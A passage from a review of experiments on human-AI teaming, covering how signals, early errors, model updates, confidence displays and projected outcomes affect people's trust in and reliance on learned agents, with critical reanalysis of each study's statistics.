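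### How often the agents should send messages

In a second experiment, Karten and colleagues had people drive one car through the blind junction alongside five to nine software cars. They recruited 142 people and kept 126. A program translated the cars' tokens into warning triangles on the squares where other cars might be, so people did not have to learn the code. The groups differed in how often the software cars sent messages.

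| Share of time steps with a message | Successful crossings | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| 50% | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| 30% | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

Success depended significantly on how often the cars sent messages (p = 0.026), and people responded fastest at the middle frequency. Karten and colleagues treat response time as a sign of mental workload. They suggest that constant messages overload people, while very infrequent ones are hard to remember. The significance test for success treats more than 2,400 crossings as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them, so it probably overstates the certainty of the effect.

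### Conventions in a card game

In Hanabi, two players build five piles of cards in order, one for each colour. Each player can see the other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Hints are limited, so players give them extra meaning through conventions. For example, pointing out a single red card might mean "play this now".

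Learned agents also develop conventions, some of which a person would be unlikely to guess. For example, some agents use a colour hint to mean that the partner should discard their fifth card.

In 2021, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play with two agents. Other-Play had learned by a method designed to discourage secret conventions and had the best published scores with unfamiliar partners. SmartBot followed rules that a programmer wrote. Each person played three games with each agent, in an order that varied between people, without knowing which was which.

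The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people preferred SmartBot. When they compared the agents at the end, they rated SmartBot as more trustworthy, more reliable and easier to understand. One person scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

The trust result depended on when the researchers asked. After each game, people rated the statement "I do not trust the agent", and their ratings did not differ significantly between agents. Asking people to compare the agents directly may be more sensitive to small differences in trust, but people who dislike an agent may also rate it lower on every question.

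The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play lower on teamwork, comfort and understanding than the 10 less experienced players did, but the two groups rated SmartBot similarly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which is harder when a partner's actions do not fit the patterns they know.

People did not clearly find either agent more mentally demanding, but some who reported little effort with Other-Play had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

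The experiment compared only one learned agent with one rule-based agent, so it cannot show that people dislike learned partners in general. It also gave people little chance to learn Other-Play's conventions. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards, but Other-Play assumes its partner has also prepared to play with strangers.

### Observations, instructions and predictions

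None of these signals conveyed a learned prediction of a future event. The lost child's token showed where the child was, and the tokens for photographs showed what an agent had seen. The software cars sent the same token whether they were about to move or brake, so the triangles showed where a car might be but not what it would do next. A Hanabi hint gives a fact about the partner's cards and often implies an instruction.

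A code for observations is probably easier to learn than a code for predictions. The software child observes its own location, so if a person goes to the wrong part of the grid, the person probably misread the token. If the token reported a prediction, the person might have read it correctly and the prediction might have been wrong. A newcomer would have to learn both what the code means and how accurate the agent is from the same outcomes.

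Prototypes could still have an advantage for predictions that have a natural order, such as the time until a gust of wind. If neighbouring tokens stood for similar times, a player who mistook one for its neighbour would be wrong by only a second or so. The experiments with locations make this plausible but do not test it.

### Learned partners with only their actions to go by

More recent studies have tested learned partners that adapt to people without sending any signals. The Overcooked agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* predicts what its human partner will do next but never shows the prediction. Before meeting anyone, it learns to recognise several types of player from games between software agents, and learns a good response to each type. During a game with a person, it gives each type a weight *w* and updates it after every action:

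$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c^{\,\eta}}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k^{\,\eta}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here, *p* is the probability that a type of player would have taken the action the person took, and *K* is the number of types. The learning rate η is 0.2. The agent spreads a share α = 0.4 of the total weight evenly across all types. Suppose there are two types with equal weights, and the person washes a plate. If the first type had an 80% chance of doing this and the second a 40% chance, the weights become about 0.52 and 0.48. The agent then plays its response to the first type. Because every type keeps some weight, the agent can switch quickly if the person changes strategy.

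Each of the 119 participants played with this agent and two other learned agents. One had learned a single response to a group of software partners. The other had trained with a wider range of computer-generated partners but did not identify types of player. The adaptive agent scored significantly higher than both. Participants also rated it higher for fluency and trust, but the researchers report that these ratings differed significantly only from those of the single-response agent.

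The reported degrees of freedom imply that the ratings come from only about 64 people and the scores from about 86. The trust questions also covered people's confidence in the agent's abilities, so an agent could get a higher rating just by playing better. People may have trusted the agent more because it adapted to them, because the team scored more, or both.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested a different learned agent, again in Overcooked. During training, they rewarded agents for actions that made a useful response from a teammate more likely. The final agent also learned to steer a team towards patterns of play that had worked well before. Ten people each played one-on-one with the agent, and another 20 played in pairs with it as the third team member. Nobody was allowed to talk. The game advanced only after everyone had chosen an action, so the agent had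 no speed advantage.

Each person or pair played on three kitchen layouts with this agent and two other learned agents. The new agent scored significantly more than both alternatives on one layout for single players and on a different one for pairs. On that first layout, single players averaged 251 points with the new agent, compared with 217 and 174 with the others. The p-value for the comparison with 174 points was 0.0039, the smallest that an exact two-sided version of the test can give with ten people after the researchers' correction. If the researchers used that version, all ten people scored more with the new agent. On the other four combinations of layout and team size, the new agent did not score significantly more than either alternative.

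Sheng and Paleja describe the ratings of their agent as generally favourable but report no significance tests for them. In the teams of three, people trusted the machine less than their human teammate. People were not allowed to talk, but they could still glance or gesture, and all but one of the pairs played in person, so they could judge each other on more than their actions. They may also have been reluctant to give another participant a low rating.

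People reacted more positively to the adaptive Overcooked agent than to Other-Play in Hanabi. The difference may come partly from the games. In Overcooked, a cook who brings a plate at the right moment is helpful even if the other player does not know why the cook did it. In Hanabi, players have to work out why their partner chose a hint or card, so a partner whose reasons are unclear is frustrating even when the score is good. Neither Overcooked study tested whether people could predict what their partner would do next, so the higher trust ratings are not evidence that people understood the agent better.

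## Experiments with imperfect predictions, stated confidence and projected outcomes

An agent that learns during use is sometimes wrong, and the person using it has to judge how much to believe it as its accuracy changes. Researchers have studied parts of this problem with agents that err at planned moments, agents that change abruptly halfway through a session, and agents that display a confidence level. In most of these experiments, the agent gave advice on one case at a time and the person made the decision, so they did not act together as people and agents do in Overcooked. Many of the agents were simulated, and the learned ones had finished learning before anyone used them.

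### Whether early errors do more damage

The participant in the winter clearing seemed to trust the agent that became useful sooner, which suggests that early reliability shapes later trust. An experiment could test this by showing every participant the same errors in different orders.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) used a simulated program that identified insects and spiders in photographs. An entomologist wrote its answers and highlighted the parts of each picture that supposedly led to them. Of the 40 answers, 19 were right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the right answers first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

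Whether the program's errors came first made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the program and overestimated its accuracy either way. Among people who knew about insects, average trust was significantly lower when the errors came first (p < 0.001). The interaction between knowledge and order was large, explaining about 20% of the variation in average trust that the other effects did not.

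However, average trust could be lower even if first impressions had no lasting influence. A participant whose trust always matched the program's accuracy so far would report very different average trust in the two orders. With the right answers first, accuracy is 100% for 19 pictures and then falls to 47.5% by the end. With the wrong answers first, it is zero for 21 pictures and then rises to 47.5%. Averaged over the eight moments when participants rated their trust, accuracy so far is about 80% in the first order and 17% in the second.

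The comparison at the end is fairer because both groups had by then seen the same 40 answers. Knowledgeable participants who had seen the errors first still gave a significantly lower estimate of the program's accuracy (p < 0.001). On the final trust questionnaire, the effect of order fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). In written comments, only 8 of the 27 knowledgeable people who saw the errors first described a slight increase in trust, and 11 said they never trusted the program. One noticed that it had improved, "but by then I distrusted the system's" answers. These results support the idea that first impressions last, although the impression here was formed by 21 wrong answers in a row.

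Like the knowledgeable participants, a player in the clearing can recognise errors, because the wind shows at once whether a warning was right. Nourani and colleagues suspect that novices would also respond to the order if they could recognise errors. But their participants only judged the program's answers. They did not have to act on them, and they lost nothing when an answer was wrong.

Experiments suggest that early errors in an algorithm's advice reduce people's reliance on it more than late errors do. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Their trust ratings fell after both early and late errors but quickly recovered. Their reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. In the two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a large early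 error caused a substantial and persistent drop in reliance, while a late one caused a smaller, temporary drop.

Early errors could reduce reliance more than late ones simply because people have seen fewer other cases. An adviser that makes its first error on its second case has been right in one case out of two, while one that makes its first error on its twelfth has been right in 11 out of 12. Someone who weighs every case equally should react more strongly to the early error and take several more cases to recover from it. Kahr and colleagues similarly suggest that people become more tolerant of an error once they have seen the system perform well. To find out whether early errors have an additional effect, researchers would have to compare people who saw early errors with people who saw late ones, measuring reliance after both groups had seen equally good records.

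Other results depend on when researchers ask about trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with labels from a simulated classifier. The classifier made either no errors or one error, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants rated their trust after the last image, so those who saw the error first had since seen 13 correct labels, while those who saw it last had seen none. A lower rating from the second group might only mean that the error was fresh in their minds. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this recency bias by arranging for a session to end well. In one earlier robot experiment they describe, errors at the end reduced trust most, but in another, severe errors at the beginning did. An abstract from the Berlin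 University Alliance also reports higher trust after an early error than after a late one, with no significant difference in reliance, but it is too brief to be strong evidence.

Trust can recover even if the agent does not improve. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants rated a robot that helps people bathe. Their ratings of its reliability, technical competence and understandability fell when it started making errors, then returned almost to their original level although the errors continued. People may have decided that the errors were harmless, which would make the recovery reasonable, or they may have become used to a robot that was less reliable than they thought.

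How people react to a bad experience also affects how much they gain from the agent later. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) measured how far people moved their own estimates towards an AI system's advice. When following the advice had made their answer worse, people relied on it less in the next case and also tended to make a larger error. The link with larger errors was clear among people who learned the outcomes (p < 0.001), but weaker and not quite significant among those who didn't. People who never learned the outcomes could not have known that the advice had hurt them, so if the weaker link is real, part of the pattern must have another cause.

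Together, the experiments support a modest version of the hypothesis, in which early errors often reduce reliance more than late ones do, at least for a while. They provide only weak evidence that early reliability matters more than accuracy over a whole session. The effect may be small in tasks such as the winter clearing, where the player decides how to use each signal. In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of an error no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how they used the predictions. None of these agents improved by learning, and participants had no reason to expect improvement. Someone who knows that an agent is learning might discount its early errors, as some users of the robot hand apparently did.

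### When an improvement makes the team worse

A learning agent may also become more accurate overall but start making errors in cases where people have come to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned that a program's predictions are reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a program that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but its errors now concern elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and follows the wrong advice.

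They tested such updates in an online game where workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with help from a simulated assistant called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so workers couldn't get better at judging the objects, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever an object was both blue and square. For each object, a worker could either accept Marvin's answer or have the correct one computed. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if he was wrong. Having the answer computed earned nothing.

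Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worwho always accepted would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents. After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, Marvin was now wrong only on some of the kinds of objects it had mislabelled before, such as those that were small as well as blue and square. For another group, it made errors on objects it had previously labelled correctly.

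The table shows the average earnings per object calculated from these payments, assuming that the incompatible update moves all of Marvin's errors to new objects. These figures are not results from the experiment.

| | Errors after the update | Worker keeps the old rule | Worker learns the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | The same 20% of objects | 3.2 cents | – |
| Compatible update | 15%, all among the old errors | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
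| Incompatible update | A different 15% | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

After the incompatible update, a worker who keeps the old rule still pays for certainty on 20% of objects, although Marvin now labels them correctly, and accepts all of Marvin's new errors. The worker now earns almost nothing, even though Marvin's accuracy has risen by five percentage points.

In the experiment, too, teams did worse after an incompatible update than they would have done with the older, less accurate Marvin, because people had to relearn when to trust the updated version. Compatible updates improved performance. The disruption was partly temporary, and performance stabilised again as people gained experience.

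Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

The incompatible update in the table has a score of 65/80, or 0.81, because the new errors affect 15 of every 80 objects that Marvin used to label correctly. Updates to real models can be less compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict repeat offending, hospital deaths and loan defaults from 200 examples, then trained new versions on 5,000. The new versions were better at ranking cases by risk in all six comparisons, but their compatibility scores were between 0.40 and 0.76.

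A developer can reduce this problem by changing what the model is penalised for during training. Write L for the ordinary training penalty on a case. The new penalty is

$$L_c=L+\lambda D$$

where D equals L if the old model got the case right and 0 otherwise. If λ is 1, an error on a case that the old model got right costs twice as much as the same error elsewhere. A larger λ favours compatibility more strongly. In simulated updates, developers could often make a model more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility cost more.

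People also trust a model on different kinds of cases, so an update that disrupts one person's work may not affect another's. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted the training penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. These figures are based on the models' predictions and don't measure how much better people worked with them.

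An agent that learns during use in effect receives a small update after every event. In the clearing, most of these updates are compatible with what the player knows, because the agent starts by missing gusts and later catches them. The main danger is that the player keeps ignoring an agent that has become useful, like a worker who keeps the old rule after a compatible update. The forgetful robot arm poses the opposite danger, because its warnings disappear at walls where the user has learned to depend on them. The compatibility score counts this kind of new error. A GVF could in principle be trained with a similar penalty for losing warnings it used to give, but Bansal and colleagues tested their penalty only on classifiers.

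### Telling people when a prediction is likely to be wrong

An agent could help people avoid both dangers by showing when its predictions are dependable. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this with 272 participants, who judged whether individual Californians earned more or less than $80,000 a year. For each person, participants saw a table of details such as age, education, occupation and working hours. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they were right.

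Most participants received predictions from a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees. It was trained on census data before the experiment and did not change during it. The researchers chose the 40 cases so that the model was right in 32, matching its overall accuracy of 80%. One group saw only the prediction, and another was also told before starting that the model was 80% accurate. A third group saw the model's confidence in each prediction, based on the average probability given by its trees.

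The fourth group saw how often the model had been right about similar people. To calculate this, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model, a single decision tree, to identify the first model's errors. The tree sorted people into small groups with similar characteristics, and the display showed the first model's accuracy for the relevant group, for example "82.5%", next to its overall accuracy. The tree correctly classified only 66% of the first model's predictions as right or wrong.

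| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups scored significantly higher than people without a model, by about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations. They answered roughly 33 cases correctly instead of 31, slightly better than the model would have done alone. The evidence is less firm than these comparisons suggest, because the overall test of differences between the five groups was not quite significant (p of about 0.06, calculated from the reported statistic). The researchers also collected the data from people without a model in a separate batch, so people were not randomly assigned to receive help or not.

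The groups that received predictions are easier to compare, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. The next table shows how the two more detailed displays changed the odds that someone followed the model, compared with seeing only its prediction. For example, if people follow advice 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. Doubling the odds to 8 to 1 means they follow it 89% of the time.

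| The model's advice was | Odds with confidence | Odds with accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | × 2.1 | × 2.2 |
| Wrong, and the display showed a low number | × 0.6 | × 0.6 |
| Wrong, and the display showed a high number | × 2.8 | × 1.9 |

All six changes are statistically significant. People followed wrong advice less often when the display warned them and more often when it falsely reassured them. The researchers had deliberately chosen four errors of each kind, and the two effects largely cancelled out, so neither display significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice overall. The higher scores therefore came mainly from following right advice more often.

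With this mixture of errors, the displays encouraged people to trust a number that only partly indicated where the model was reliable. The same displays could lower the score if a model made most of its errors with high confidence. The researchers suggest that showing accuracy for similar people led to slightly better calibration than showing confidence, but the difference was not significant. Knowing only the overall accuracy made people follow the model more without helping them to recognise its errors.

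Behzad and colleagues also expected the accuracy display to improve understanding. Participants rated statements such as "The AI knows its own limitations" and said how confident they were that they knew how the model made its suggestions. The groups did not differ significantly. These ratings measure only how well people think they understand a model.

### Confidence and delegation in a trivia tournament

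Confidence was much less useful in a tournament where people worked with many different agents. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams, who played 24 games with 16 AI agents. Other people had built the agents from language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team chose two agents before a round, knowing only their nicknames and what it had seen them do.

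The first kind of question tested delegation. A moderator read out clues that became easier, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points, but a wrong interruption lost five and stopped the whole team from answering. Teams could not check an agent's answer first, but they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. One team did so after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ".

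Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active, according to the researchers' estimates. Together, these eight teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect knowledge of the questions and the agents' answers. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Even so, 73% of muting decisions came later than would have been best, often after the agent had lost points. Another 18% came too early, by 9.8 questions on average.

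Some of this delay is unavoidable. One wrong answer is weak evidence that an agent is bad, so a sensible team waits for more. Measuring teams against perfect foresight counts this caution as an error. A fairer standard would be the best decision a team could make from the answers it had already heard. Gor and colleagues also had to estimate what would have happened if a team had decided differently, and they could not know whether a person would have answered correctly after an agent was muted.

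The second kind of question tested whether people accept an agent's answer. A team agreed on its own answer, then saw each agent's answer, explanation and confidence score before giving its official answer.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The team's own first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two agents on every question | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

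People and agents therefore did better together than either did alone. The teams seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%), and slightly more often failed to adopt a right answer when their own was wrong (3.9%). These rates are low partly because in about half of the cases the team had no answer or little confidence in it. In those cases, it adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time.

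When the agents disagreed, choosing an answer by their stated confidence was right only 52.3% of the time, close to chance. In one example, an agent was 93% confident that carbon lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, while another was 87% confident in the correct answer, nitrogen. Because the agents came from different builders and had no common confidence scale, one agent's 93% could mean a lower chance of being correct than another's 87%. In the income experiment, by contrast, all confidence scores came from one model, and people could learn from feedback what a high or low score meant.

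The players seem to have recognised this problem. They cited confidence as the reason for only 2.2% of their revisions, and agreement between agents for 54.8%. Teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both agents gave it, but only 45% of the time when just one did. An agent's agreement with the team could also mislead it. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer in 64.5% of cases.

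Agreement is good evidence only if the agents make different mistakes. Several of the 16 agents used the same language models, so they could easily have made the same errors. This also applies to a person and a prediction agent that use the same information. If a player expects wind after 20 seconds because the last three gusts came at that interval, agreement from an agent that learned from the same three gusts adds little evidence.

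Teams learned which agents to believe. When the agents disagreed on the hardest questions, teams picked the right agent more often as the tournament went on, rising from 27.1% to 75.0% of the time. The order in which teams chose agents also correlated with the agents' actual performance, at 0.76 in person and 0.57 online. However, the question themes changed between rounds, and both correlations come from only eight agents. The results suggest that people can learn how reliable an agent is by watching it, provided its abilities stay fixed and each answer is soon marked right or wrong.

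### Blaming the wrong adviser

People find it harder to learn which agent to trust when the result comes only after a series of decisions. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) analysed data from 26 people who commanded aircraft in a naval battle game. One agent advised them on how many aircraft to use for defence, and another on how many for attack. Both agents had been trained by reinforcement learning before the experiment, without a human player. Players had five aircraft and made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. The final score depended on the damage to each side's aircraft carrier.

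Neither adviser was fully reliable. The defence adviser usually recommended sending aircraft immediately and in groups, although players scored higher when they sent aircraft late and gradually. The attack adviser recommended attacking early. Attack timing affected the score less, so a player who lost after following both advisers would usually have gained more by changing the defence.

Instead, players often kept their defence the same and delayed their attacks after a bad game, but did so much less often after a good one (p = 0.002). They also moved towards more defensive strategies after very bad results than after very good ones, a moderate difference (r = −0.30, p = 0.043). Parakh and Feigh conclude that people blamed the wrong part of their play and, by extension, the wrong adviser.

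This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Holding aircraft back after a heavy loss is a natural precaution that players could take without blaming the attack adviser. After every game, the researchers asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had given completely incorrect advice, but the published analysis uses only the players' moves. Comparing the answers with the moves would show whether players had lost trust in the wrong adviser.

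The order of the games creates another problem. Most players cycled through medium, easy and hard games, in that order. Scores tended to be better in easy games and worse in hard ones, so a good result often came just before a hard game and a bad result just before a medium one. Players could see the enemy's strength, so they may have changed their timing in response to the next game's difficulty rather than the last game's result.

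The statistics may also exaggerate the effect. The main comparison models the number of changes from one game to the next. After bad games, the coefficients imply an average of 5.5 changes among players who had attacked early and 1 among those who had attacked late. But more players may have attacked early in those games. Unless the analysis adjusted for this, the higher count does not mean that a larger share of them changed their minds.

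This problem should be smaller in the winter clearing, where a player learns within seconds whether a warning was right. It could still arise when several predictions contribute to one result. For example, a person with an artificial arm who drops a cup may not know whether the cause was a late warning about grip force, an unexpected switch between joints or their own movement. If all these predictions reached the person as the same vibration, they would be even harder to tell apart.

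### Showing what the agent expects to happen

Showing the expected result of each suggestion when the agent makes it might remedy delayed feedback. Human-factors researchers developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model for people who supervise autonomous systems. It distinguishes three levels of information, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness that SAGAT measures: perceiving, comprehending and projecting. The table gives invented examples for the defence adviser in the naval game.

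| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal and what it is doing or proposing | Send two aircraft to defend the carrier |
| 2 | The reasons for it | Three enemy aircraft are approaching |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | In two minutes, the carrier will probably have 60% to 80% of its health left |

A vibration that warns of wind belongs almost entirely to the third level. The player learns what is about to happen, but not what the agent is doing or why it expects the event. Even the third-level information is incomplete, because an on-off signal doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. The arrows in Overcooked mostly show the first level, what the cook intends to do. The animated paths in the remote-manipulation experiment showed operators where the robot's hands would go, but not how likely the movement was to succeed.

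The income experiment nearly isolates the effect of confidence, which is one part of the third level. Everyone with a model saw its prediction, and one group also saw its confidence. Adding confidence raised the average score by 3.5 percentage points compared with showing the prediction alone. The experiment did not measure workload on a standard scale. It also provides little evidence about projecting the consequences of an action, because each judgement concerned a fact that was already settled. In the trivia tournament, explanations and confidence appeared together, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the second level from that of the third.

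In the experiment with naval advisers, half of the players saw a confidence score based on the logarithm of the probability with which the agent's policy chose the recommended action. A designer can easily confuse this score with a projected outcome, but it measures how strongly the agent favors that action over others, not how likely the action is to succeed. An agent can strongly favor a bad plan, especially in a situation unlike those it met in training, and Parakh and Feigh warn that this may happen when people depart from its advice.

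The adviser could improve the display by learning a GVF for something concrete, such as the carrier's health in two minutes. The player could then compare this projection with what happened. If the defence adviser repeatedly projected 70% and the carrier ended up with 40%, the player would have reason to doubt that adviser in particular before the game ended.

The projection would have to account for the player's next action. If the adviser assumes that the player will send two aircraft and the player sends none, a wrong projection is not evidence against the adviser. The display would therefore need to show the assumed action or a projection for each choice. Several projections would take longer to read, though, and the naval players had only 30 seconds for each decision.

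Researchers could test whether projections are worth this effort by giving everyone the same recommendations and reasons, then adding the projected outcome for some people and the projected outcome and its uncertainty for others. Some projections would have to be wrong, to test whether people can tell which ones to believe.

The kind of team would also matter. Hughes and Habli distinguish teams in which one member acts before the other from teams in which members respond to each other continuously. When members respond continuously, a projection may be out of date by the time the person has read it.
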